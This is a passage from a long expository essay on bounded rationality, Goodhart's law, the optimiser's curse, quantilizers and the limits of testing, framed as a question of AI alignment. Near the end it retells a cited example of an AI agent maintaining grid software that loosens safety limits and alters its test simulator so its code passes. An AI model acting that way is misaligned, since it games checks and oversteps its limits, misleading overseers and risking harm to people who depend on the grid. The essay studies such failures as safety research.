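The rule can go badly wrong if the agent estimates the probability of harm from typical candidates but selected this one for its high proxy score. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible plans are harmful, so that p is 0.001 for a plan picked at random. The agent picks from the 100 plans with the best proxy scores. If harm were unrelated to the score, probably none of those 100 would be harmful. But if causing the harm also tends to raise the score, 40 of them might be. The probability of harm is then 0.4 and a check is worth up to 3,200 units, whereas an agent that relied on the average for all plans would not spend 10.

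The detection rate can be wrong for the same reason. A check that catches 80% of ordinary harms may catch a much smaller share of the harms in candidates selected by a long search, especially if the search has already dropped candidates that failed a similar check. Even if it catches only a tenth of those harms, the check in this example is still worth 400 units.

Selection can also make harm less likely. If exhausted nurses work slowly, rotas that exhaust them will tend to have long waits, and a scheduler that minimises waiting time will avoid most of them without checking for exhaustion. The rule should therefore use the probability of harm given that the search chose this candidate, which may be higher or lower than the average across candidates.

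An agent can estimate what share of its top-scoring plans are harmful by checking some of them instead of a random sample of all plans. If 40 of the best 100 are harmful and each check detects a harmful plan 80% of the time, ten checks will reveal at least one about 98% of the time. If all ten plans pass, that is weaker evidence of safety, because this would happen about one time in six even if 20 of the 100 were harmful.

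### How long to think about thinking

An agent that uses the rule has to estimate p, d and L, which also takes computation. It could first work out whether the estimates are worth making, but then perhaps it should ask whether working that out is worthwhile. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The saver can choose an amount, a method for choosing an amount, a method for choosing that method, and so on without end. Thorstad notes that each further level takes rapidly more computation and soon brings little extra benefit.

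Some theorists have tried to solve the problem at the limit of all these levels. They prove that the series converges under certain conditions, and they call an act rational if the solution at the limit leads to it. This is a strange account of an agent with limited computation, because the problem at the limit is far larger than the one the agent started with.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what the designer optimises. Good's type II rationality looks for the best sequence of computations for each decision, and they point out that finding this sequence is often harder than the decision itself. They propose to look for the best program for the machine instead. Such a program is bounded-optimal, and they define it as

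l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run.

Here E is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on machine M in those environments. V accounts for every delay, because the world carries on while the program computes. A program that spends an hour deciding how to decide is scored on its late action. The regress stops because the agent runs its program without having to justify its way of thinking at a further level. That program is better or worse than others that could have run on the same machine.

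Russell and Subramanian give chess as an example. A program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move in every position, but in a tournament it would run out of time and lose. On a computer with eight megabytes of memory, some program would score best against human grandmasters under tournament rules, though they do not identify it.

For much simpler agents, they can identify the best program. In one of their examples, an agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has. If it runs only the slowest procedure, it has a 30% chance of finishing before the deadline, so the expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it runs the fastest and then the 5-second one, it has only the 0.2 answer when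 the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and the 0.5 answer when it falls later. The expected value is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest that any order of the three can achieve.

When each second of thinking carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its time. The rule for checks is a special case. "Check, then act" has a quality p × d × L higher than "act at once", so it is the better program if the penalty for the time spent checking is less than p × d × L.

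Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters by reading their postcodes. It can run neural networks of different speeds, and must deal with each letter before the next one arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, without extra computing power. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular, since a quick first answer is useful when the time available is uncertain.

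They also consider an agent that does not know how much time it will have. It can run a program designed for a one-second deadline, then one for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline. With a five-second deadline, for example, finishing the eight-second program takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds of the original machine's time, and the faster machine provides 20. If there is no deadline but taking longer is worse, somebody still has to specify how good an answer must be for the program to stop, much as in satisficing.

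### Who finds the program, and what it is best at

Bounded optimality shifts much of the agent's problem to the designer, who has to choose the program. Eight megabytes is about 67 million bits, which allows about 2^67,000,000 programs. Russell and Subramanian could solve their examples because the agent only had to put a few ready-made procedures in order. They expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach with richer sets of programs, and thought learning would play a large part in finding good ones.

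The program is also best only for the objective that the designer supplies. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, as part of the problem the designer has to solve. If the hospital supplies waiting time as the utility, harm that doesn't lengthen waits has an L of zero, so a bounded-optimal scheduler will score another plan instead of checking for it. Improving the program makes this worse, because it then spends less time on anything the proxy doesn't reward. The designer therefore has to include the harm in the objective or require the check regardless of its value under that objective.

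The set of environments matters for a similar reason. If the designer evaluates programs on ordinary weeks and leaves out epidemics, a program that never prepares for an epidemic will look better than one that spends time preparing.

### Do people make the best use of limited thought?

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a method called resource-rational analysis. The researcher describes the problem a person is solving, lists the available mental strategies and the time and mental effort each takes, and works out which strategy best balances good results against that time and effort. The researcher then compares that strategy with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

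An apparent mistake may be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose someone estimates a quantity by starting from a number that is 64 too low and adjusting it upwards. Each adjustment halves the remaining error, but the effort it takes is as bad for her as an error of 3. The fourth adjustment cuts the error from 8 to 4, so it is worth making. The fifth would remove only 2, so she stops at an estimate that is still 4 too low. Her estimates will always lean towards her starting point, but she could not do better given the effort each adjustment takes.

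The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues object that finding the best use of limited resources can itself be intractable. The benefit of one mental step may depend on which others the person takes, so anyone looking for the best strategy may have to compare every combination of steps. The difficulty remains even if evolution or learning, rather than the person, has to find the strategy, because they also have limited time and trials.

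This is a good objection to assuming that people's strategies are optimal, but like other worst-case results, it doesn't show that the strategies are bad. A researcher who doesn't know the optimal strategy can still test the more modest claim that people's strategy does better than several alternatives that use the same amount of computation.

### Agents that change their own programs

So far the agent's program has stayed fixed. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if an agent can replace its own way of choosing actions. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown that this is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that judges changes by its current goals, because it would never choose a change that it expected to serve those goals worse.

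In the model of Tětek and colleagues, the agent picks an action at each step and the policy it will use at the next step. It receives between 0 and 1 units of utility per step and discounts later utility by a factor γ for each step of delay. They compare an agent that chooses slightly suboptimal actions with agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor.

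Only imperfect choice makes the losses grow over time. Suppose the agent's choices lose it at most ε in total discounted utility, as judged at the start. A loss of δ at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1) × δ, so δ can be as large as ε / γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps. After about 66 steps it reaches 10, which is all the utility the agent could still obtain. By then, an agent that began with nearly optimal choices could have turned itself into one that achieves nothing.

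An agent with a slightly wrong utility function also loses something, but the bound on its loss stays the same at every step. If its utility function is never off by more than 0.01 and γ is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10. Because it optimises its own utility function perfectly, it never adopts a policy that it rates as worse, and its ratings are nearly right.

This should not reassure anyone about proxies, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the error in the utility function is small in every possible situation. A proxy that is accurate in ordinary cases but very wrong in unusual ones does not satisfy that assumption. The growing losses also depend on the agent being able to change itself without limit and on nobody correcting it. The result describes the worst case, and they say explicitly that not every such agent will do this badly.

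The losses also matter only if the designer cares more about the future than the discount factor implies, and used discounting just to keep the calculation manageable. Such a discount has a similar effect on the rule for checks. If the loss of 10,000 lies 66 steps ahead and γ is 0.9, the agent counts it as about 10, and a check that was worth 8 units is now worth less than a hundredth of a unit.

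### Criteria of right action and procedures for deciding

Moral philosophers have long faced a version of this problem. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and critics object that nobody has time to calculate them. John Stuart Mill answered in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people have had the whole of human history to learn what effects actions tend to have. He compared them to sailors, who go to sea with the astronomical tables already calculated.

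R. Eugene Bales set out the modern reply in 1971. It distinguishes a criterion of right action, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how someone chooses an act. A doctor can accept that consequences make an act right and still decide by following a checklist, if doctors who do so get better results than doctors who calculate consequences. The same distinction applies to bounded optimality. The utility function is the standard for judging programs, but Russell and Subramanian note that the best program need not contain it.

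If the rationality of an act is distinct from the rationality of the deliberation behind it, good deliberation can lead to a wrong act. Thorstad gives the example of a traveller who decides to take the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and serves breakfast. She passes up an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Simon held that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which makes the booking rational. Thorstad objects that this forces us to give the act and the deliberation the same verdict, and argues for judging them separately, so that we can say she searched sensibly but booked the wrong room.

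In the same way, the hospital may be right to adopt only rotas that have passed the simulator's tests, even if this sometimes means missing the best one.

The distinction answers the charge that consequentialism requires an impossible calculation before every act. But somebody still has to judge which procedures have good consequences, and the easiest way is to look at how they have worked so far. Their track record is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If one decision in a thousand would lead to a disaster, a hospital that makes 200 decisions without any checks has about an 82% chance of seeing no disaster, in which case its records will show only the time saved by skipping checks.

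## What happens to the goal as more candidates are searched

Each further candidate that an agent scores might be better than all the earlier ones or only more overrated by the proxy. We can examine which is more likely using the model behind regressional failures, in which a candidate's proxy score M is its true value G plus an error. The agent draws n candidates at random and picks the one with the highest M.

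### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. They define a project's true value as the figure she would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power, so her errors come from the limits of her analysis. They assume her estimates are unbiased, meaning the errors for any given project average zero. Even so, the project she picks will on average be worth less than she estimated.

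In the simplest example, three projects are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision-maker who picks that project should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85. With ten worthless projects, the expected shortfall is 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any distribution of errors. The proof compares the project with the highest estimate to the project that is truly best. The chosen project has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its error, the estimate minus the true value, is at least as large. The truly best project's error averages zero, because which project is best depends only on the true values, whatever the manager estimated. The chosen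 project's error must therefore average zero or more.

The curse is milder when the projects differ a lot. If three projects are one standard deviation apart, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and her average disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected, tracing the mistake to their simulation. Errors that all the projects share also do less damage, because the manager still picks the right project if she overestimates them all by the same amount.

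### Normal errors

Suppose the true values also vary, with G and the error independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum M has a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41). The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6. Because G and the error have equal variances, half of this is error on average, as in the earlier example, and the winner's true value is about 2.3. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4.

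The overstatement has grown from 2.3 to 3.4, but the true value has grown too. An agent with a proxy like this benefits from searching more candidates as long as scoring them takes little compute.

More generally, the share of the winner's score that comes from G is the variance of G divided by the variance of M. If the error's standard deviation is half that of G, the share is 80%. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes that searching more candidates doesn't change this share, and that only a better proxy can raise it. For large n, the winner's score grows only in proportion to √(2 ln n). Doubling the winning score from 1,000 candidates would take about ten billion candidates.

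An agent that knows the share can multiply every score by it, which removes the predictable disappointment. This does not change which candidate ranks first if the proxy is equally accurate for all of them, but it can if the accuracy differs. Suppose the hospital's scheduler knows that its errors have a variance of 3 for plans that reorganise the operating theatres and 1 for plans that only move shifts, while true values have a variance of 1. A theatre plan that scores 8 has an expected value of 2, and a shift plan that scores 5 has an expected value of 2.5, so the shift plan is the better choice.

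Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme example, in which the proxy is the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. If true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a candidate that scores 9 almost certainly has a true value of −1, and one that scores −8 almost certainly has a true value of 2.

Smith and Winkler recommend corrections of this kind. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that they use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values partly from the candidates themselves. The agent still needs to know how the errors are distributed, and Ben-Haim asks where it would get that information. The agent may learn the typical size of an error from ordinary candidates but little about the largest errors, which matter most in a long search.

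### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average. A tail is light if the probability of exceeding a value falls at least exponentially as the value grows, and heavy if it falls more slowly. A normal error, which has a light tail, exceeds 4 in about one in 32,000 candidates if its standard deviation is 1, and exceeds 8 in about one in 1.6 quadrillion. In a power law, which has a heavy tail, each doubling of an error's size divides its probability by about the same factor.

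Suppose this factor is 5.7 and everything else stays as in the normal example, so the true values are the same and the errors have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 then scores about 15 and has a true value of about 0.3. The top-scoring candidate out of a million scores about 250 and has a true value of about 0.02, hardly better than a candidate picked at random.

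If the errors are normal, a candidate that scores 20 is far more likely to have a true value of 10 and an error of 10 than a true value of 0 and an error of 20, because under a normal distribution one extreme value is less likely than two moderate ones together. With the power law, an error of 20 is only about ten times rarer than an error of 10, while a true value of 10 is still extremely rare. Almost every candidate that scores 20 therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error. The more candidates the agent scores, the larger the biggest error becomes, and the less the true value affects which candidate wins.

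### Weak, strong and benign forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use this model to distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, selecting on the proxy eventually stops helping the goal as the agent keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of candidates. In the strong form, further selection harms the goal, and among the selected candidates a higher proxy score goes with a lower true value.

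The weak form occurs when true values lie between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponentially distributed. Beyond a certain score, raising the cutoff eliminates the same proportion of good and bad candidates, so the average true value of the rest stays the same.

With power-law errors, raising the minimum proxy score eliminates a larger proportion of the good candidates than of the bad ones. The bad candidates needed larger errors to reach the previous minimum, and the larger a power-law error is, the more it must increase to become much rarer. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every error is at least 0.1, and the factor is again 5.7. The average true value is 0.5 among all candidates and about 0.90 in the top tenth by proxy score. It then falls to 0.64 in the top one in 730 and 0.55 in the top one in 13,000, and in the limit it returns to 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

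If the true values also follow a power law, the result depends on whether they or the errors have the heavier tail. If the true values do, an agent looking for rare, enormous successes may have a proxy that becomes more reliable among the highest-scoring candidates, because the successes dwarf the errors. If the errors do, the strong form returns, though possibly only under very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it appears only when the agent keeps fewer than about one candidate in four million. They also tried log-normal errors, which are heavy-tailed but don't follow a power law. In their computations the goal rose, fell and then rose again, but they have no proof of this and warn that the numbers may be unreliable.

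They suggest a rough limit on selection for dangerous cases. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is ρ, the agent should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about half, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule seems too cautious in some cases. In the example with true values between 0 and 1, the proxy has a correlation of 0.89, so the rule would have the agent keep about the top half, but the goal keeps improving until only about the top tenth are kept.

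All of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case where the error depends on the true value, with worse candidates having heavier-tailed errors. The errors still have mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but the goal falls without limit as selection increases.

A proxy can correlate strongly with a goal and still select a poor candidate, as a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has already seen. The goal is his satisfaction over 100 rounds, and the proxy is the same calculation with the drift underestimated. Although the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal over 100,000 random versions of the program, the version that scored highest on the proxy achieved a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.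 El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the model as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, because it is so simple.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and change the definitions. They call the law benign if the proxy's correlation with the goal fades at high proxy values but the goal still rises towards its maximum. It is weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong only if the goal falls to its minimum, so the two papers use different names for some of the same cases.

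| True values and errors | What happens to the goal | Name in the 2024 paper | Name in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded true values, exponential errors | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded true values, independent power-law errors | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Power-law errors that are largest for bad candidates | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |

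Dependence between the errors and the true values makes little difference in the normal case, as long as the errors vary less than the true values. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance, which is positive if better candidates tend to have larger errors. A selected candidate's true value is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times its score. With a = 4 and b = 1, the true value is about 80% of the score if c is 0, and 71% if c is 1. If c is −1, it is about 100%, because good candidates tend to score too low, so a candidate needs a higher true value to reach a high score.

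If heavy-tailed errors depend on the true value, searching more candidates can make the goal worse instead of just failing to improve it. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, true values range upwards from 0 with an average of 1, and the errors follow a power law but tend to be large where the true value is small. Selecting on the proxy drives the goal towards 0. They find that the goal falls faster as the proxy score rises when the errors have a lighter tail, but a lighter tail also makes high scores rarer, so an agent has to search more candidates to reach them. For a given fraction of candidates kept, the fall is the same for every tail in their example. In the top thousandth by proxy score, the average true value is about a thousandth.

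### Where to spend ten checks

Suppose the agent can check only ten candidates out of a million. For simplicity, each check reveals the candidate's exact true value, and the agent then takes the best of the ten. It could check the ten candidates with the highest proxy scores, or ten picked at random. The table gives the average true value of the candidate it takes when true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and errors follow either the normal distribution or the power law used above.

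| What the agent does | Normal errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the top scorer without checking | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| Checks ten random candidates | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Checks the ten top scorers | 4.3 | 1.6 |

With normal errors, checking the shortlist works better than checking ten random candidates. Ten random checks are worse than none, because they discard the proxy's information about the other candidates. With power-law errors, the top ten are practically a random sample, so it hardly matters which ten the agent checks. Checking helps more, though, raising the value of the agent's choice by about 1.6, compared with 0.9 when the errors are normal.

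If candidates with large errors tend to have low true values, a shortlist of top scorers can be much worse than a random sample. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the best of ten random candidates is worth 2.9 on average, while the ten top scorers out of a million are all worth almost nothing.

An agent that doesn't know which of these situations it is in can split its checks. Checking five top scorers and five random candidates gives about 4.1 with normal errors, a loss of only 0.2, and about 2.3 in the example where the shortlist is worthless. Comparing the two groups also provides evidence about the proxy. If the top scorers are no better than the random candidates, further search on that proxy is probably a waste of time.

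### Quantilizers

Another approach limits the damage without requiring knowledge of the tails. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust. It picks an action at random from the top fraction q of this distribution, as ranked by the proxy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem she wanted to solve with a program that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it crashes the market.

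At the hospital, the trusted distribution could be the rotas that its experienced managers would draw up by hand. Let P(a) be the probability that a manager draws up rota a, and let h(a) be the harm it would do, which is never negative. The managers' average harm is

c = Σ P(a) × h(a).

A quantilizer picks rota a with probability P(a)/q if it is in the top fraction q, and with probability 0 otherwise. No rota becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P, so the expected harm is at most c/q. If one in 10,000 of the managers' rotas would lead to a disaster, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1% chance of causing one. The chance is that high only if every disastrous rota is in the top 1%.

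The derivation holds however the harm is related to the proxy, even if the most harmful rotas all have excellent scores. An agent that simply picks the top-scoring rota fails badly in that case. But c must count only harms, because if the hospital subtracts unexpected benefits from it, selection could remove the benefits and leave the harms.

A similar bound applies to an agent that draws n candidates from the trusted distribution and takes the highest-scoring one. The probability that a particular rota appears in n draws is at most n × P(a), so the expected harm is at most n × c. Scoring 100 trusted rotas instead of one can therefore multiply the expected harm by at most 100. The bound is useless if the starting distribution is dangerous. The scheduler in the first hospital example drew from all possible plans, an eighth of which were harmful, so after eight draws the bound allows a disaster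 every time.

Taylor proved that quantilizing achieves the highest average proxy score of any method that makes no action more than a given number of times as likely as before, as *When to use quantilization* explains. For normally distributed scores, a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 draws, which has the same bound on harm, averages 2.51.

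This safety requires the agent to give up the very best candidates. With normal true values and errors of equal variance, a pick from the top tenth is worth 1.2 on average, one from the top hundredth 1.9, and one from the top thousandth 2.4, while the best of a million candidates is worth 3.4. Each tenfold narrowing adds less value than the one before but multiplies the permitted harm by ten. With the independent power-law errors, the agent loses nothing by this restraint, because the best of a million is worth only 0.02.

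Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their average harm. Past records help only to a limited extent. If 3,000 of the managers' rotas have led to no disaster, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would lead to one. For a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%, this guarantees only that the probability of a disaster is below 10%. A program that imitates the managers may also produce rotas that no manager would draw up, which the records don't cover. But if it imitates them perfectly, it will never find a good rota that they couldn't have thought of.

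The factors also multiply over a series of decisions. An agent that makes 20 choices, each from the top half, can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it would be without that selection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to planning over many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

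### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance how much optimisation is too much. Nobody can write human preferences as a formula, so nobody can work out what kind of tail the proxy's error has. Maier and colleagues think the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for such systems, because the error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

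Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. The theorems also give the idea of a strong default less support than the researchers suggest. They say that the error must have a thinner tail than the goal to avoid the strong form, but in the normal case both tails are equally light and the goal keeps rising.

A more serious objection is that people can judge things they cannot define. A developer can ask people to rate samples of a system's outputs at each level of selection, and stop when the ratings no longer improve. Researchers have measured how such ratings change with selection for language models. Extreme proxy scores are also a warning sign. In the power-law example, the best of a million candidates scores 250, while typical scores lie within 2 or 3 of zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed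 Rewards* (2026) shows that if the scores belong to a class that includes some heavy-tailed distributions but no power laws, taking the best of n avoids the most severe breakdown as long as n stays within a set budget.

The scores may look normal in the worst cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a proxy can have a light upper tail while both the true value and the error have heavy ones. For example, a plan with a true value of −1,000 and an error of 1,005 has an unremarkable score of 5.

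*All I know is Goodhart* responds to this kind of pessimism by arguing that Goodhart's law is useful information. If we know that maximising the proxy would do more harm than doing nothing, we can rule out every possible true objective under which maximising it would be good. An agent that takes this into account will no longer simply maximise the proxy.

A commenter answered with an example in which someone wants to maximise x + 2y but maximises only x, because y has always been 10 and he has never noticed that it matters. He starts at x = 2, with a total of 22. Unknown to him, x and y draw on the same resources and can add up to at most 20. Raising x to 10 brings the total to 30. After that, each extra unit of x reduces y by one, and at x = 20 the total is 20, less than the 22 he started with. He should never have begun if the resources had been used up at the start, and he should never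 stop if they were unlimited. He can't work out from Goodhart's law alone which of these situations he is in.

He can't calculate the breaking point in advance, but he could notice it if he raised x slowly and checked how happy he was. So Maier and colleagues are right that a developer cannot calculate the point from the proxy alone, but a developer may still be able to find it in time. Their proposal to stop early enough to leave a safety margin makes sense only if developers have some idea where the danger begins. Quantilizers offer a better argument for a limit, because developers can set q from the harm they are willing to risk without knowing where the goal would start to fall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, Goldilocks' law, about proxies that are useful only under such limits.

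Increasing optimisation pressure slowly works if the harm appears quickly, grows gradually and can still be undone. Demski and Garrabrant say that extremal failures may come with little or no warning. A developer can get some idea of what the top 1% of outputs are like from ratings of 1,000 random ones, but that sample will probably include none from the top millionth.

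## Why a finite number of checks misses harmful outcomes

Suppose one plan in a million is harmful, and a developer checks 10,000 plans at random. She has about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. An optimiser that then scores ten million plans will score about ten harmful ones, and will pick one of them if the harm raises the proxy score.

Checks that find no harm still put an upper limit on how common harmful plans are. If a share p of all plans is harmful, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The hospital's 95% confidence in its managers' rotas, after 3,000 rotas without a disaster, comes from this rule. The rule applies only to plans drawn at random in the same way. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, an optimiser that draws 1,000 plans and takes the best has a 63% chance of drawing at least one harmful plan.

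The developer would need nearly 600 million clean checks to be 95% confident that a search over ten million plans has at most a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Checking all ten million plans would take about a sixtieth as many checks.

Checking only the plan the optimiser picks takes even less work. A single check is enough if it shows for certain whether the plan is harmful. But many plans are harmless in most circumstances and harmful in a few, and a check usually tests only some of them.

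### Harms that depend on several conditions

A program that calculates drug doses from 40 yes-or-no facts about a patient has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so 10,000 tests cover less than one in 100 million of them. How much this low coverage matters depends on the harm.

For simplicity, suppose each fact is true of half of all patients, independently of the others. If the program gives a dangerous dose whenever three particular facts are true, it endangers one patient in eight, and 50 random tests will reveal this 99.9% of the time. If the danger requires 20 particular facts, it affects about one patient in a million, and 10,000 random tests will probably miss it. Two independent conditions that each affect one patient in a thousand also occur together in one patient in a million. A pharmacist who suspects that those two conditions interact badly can test for it with one invented patient,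 whereas 10,000 random tests would probably miss it.

Tests are also weaker evidence if the developer uses them to choose the program. Suppose she has 1,000 versions, each of which gives the wrong dose to a different 1% of patients, and she keeps one that passes 500 tests. About seven versions will pass by luck. The 3/n rule would suggest that her chosen version fails fewer than 0.6% of patients, but it fails 1%. Another 500 tests on new patients would have a 99% chance of catching at least one wrong dose.

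### Nayebi on reaching agreement

The dosing example assumes that everyone knows which doses are wrong. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on such judgements. His model has N agents and M tasks. In each task, the world is in one of D states, and an objective gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about how probable the states are. They announce the values they expect, and each announcement lets the others rule out some states. They agree once, with probability above 1 − δ, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε in every task.

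Nayebi proves that, in some cases, the agents must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε). Doubling the number of tasks, M, doubles this lower bound, and doubling the number of agents, N, quadruples it. The bound holds even if every agent reasons perfectly and has unlimited computing power, because the agents still need information they can get only from each other.

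He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The formula by itself doesn't support a claim that strong, since a thousand values require only about a thousand times as much computation as one. The amount of computation becomes astronomical if the number of separate objectives does, for example if people need a different objective for every state of the world. The theorem can't establish whether human values are like that.

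The number of states, D, also matters. Nayebi considers protocols in which each message changes beliefs by a limited factor and the agents use a particular method to arrive at shared starting beliefs. In these protocols, the number of bits can also grow in proportion to D times the initial distance between the agents' beliefs. For the dosing program's patients, D would be about a trillion. Agreement is still possible in principle, because Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches it, using a number of messages that grows in proportion to D.

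Agents with limited computing power do much worse. In this part of the model, they can evaluate the objective in a given state and sample from another agent's beliefs, but they have no full description of either. For two such agents with a single task, shared starting beliefs and very loose tolerances, Nayebi's guarantee involves a number of operations with about 19 trillion digits. Most of that comes from requiring their conversation to look almost like one between perfect reasoners. The figure is an upper limit for one method, so a faster method may exist.

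Nayebi's lower limit for sampling is more informative. He shows that for any protocol of the sampling type he studies, there are two agents whose beliefs differ by a small amount ν and who need at least about 1/ν samples before they can begin. As with rare harmful plans, this is because agents who disagree only about something with probability ν need about 1/ν samples to come across it. He then sets ν to about e^(−D), so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states.

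With 40 states, that is about 2 × 10^17 samples. But anyone who could list the 40 states could evaluate the objective in all of them in 40 steps. The difficulty comes more from the rare state's low probability, and from having to learn about beliefs by sampling, than from the size of the state space.

Nayebi concludes from these results that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". "Globally" refers to the whole state space, and "inevitable" means that a limited number of samples or messages will leave some rare states uncovered in some tasks. The sampling theorem doesn't involve an optimiser or require the rare state to be harmful. A state with a probability of e^(−40) will practically never come up by chance, so a disagreement about it is harmless unless something makes the state much more likely. An optimiser can do that if the state has a high proxy score, but that requires a further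 assumption about the proxy.

Nayebi recommends aiming checks at the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, rather than trying to cover all of it uniformly. The pharmacist in the dosing example does this, and the approach depends on someone having a good idea of which parts those are.

The word "inevitable" is common in this literature. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the word to any optimisation under information bottlenecks, although it calls the underlying idea a hypothesis.

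### How much a designer has to specify in advance

Unlike Nayebi's agents, who can keep talking until they agree, a designer who writes an objective before the AI system starts work has to anticipate everything. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy calculate how much information such an objective must contain to be safe.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down automatically to prevent damage when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. So the agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer can forbid both tricks once she knows about them, but they argue that there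 are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

They define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first is controlled by an untrained neural network and knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes. It will probably fall over and lie there, useless but doing little damage. The second understands the world perfectly and maximises an objective unrelated to its designer's wishes, so it might make the world unrecognisable. The designer sets a safety threshold somewhere between the results of the two, and any outcome below it counts as catastrophic. A catastrophe is therefore always worse than having the useless robot, but it need not destroy the world.

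Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits that the objective must contain about the designer's wishes if a fully capable agent is to reach the threshold on average:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here t is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best outcomes are worth 1. The baseline b is the average result of maximising an objective that contains no information, plus half the standard deviation of that result. The attainability a is the probability, averaged over all the environments a capable agent might be in, that the agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes this probability highest.

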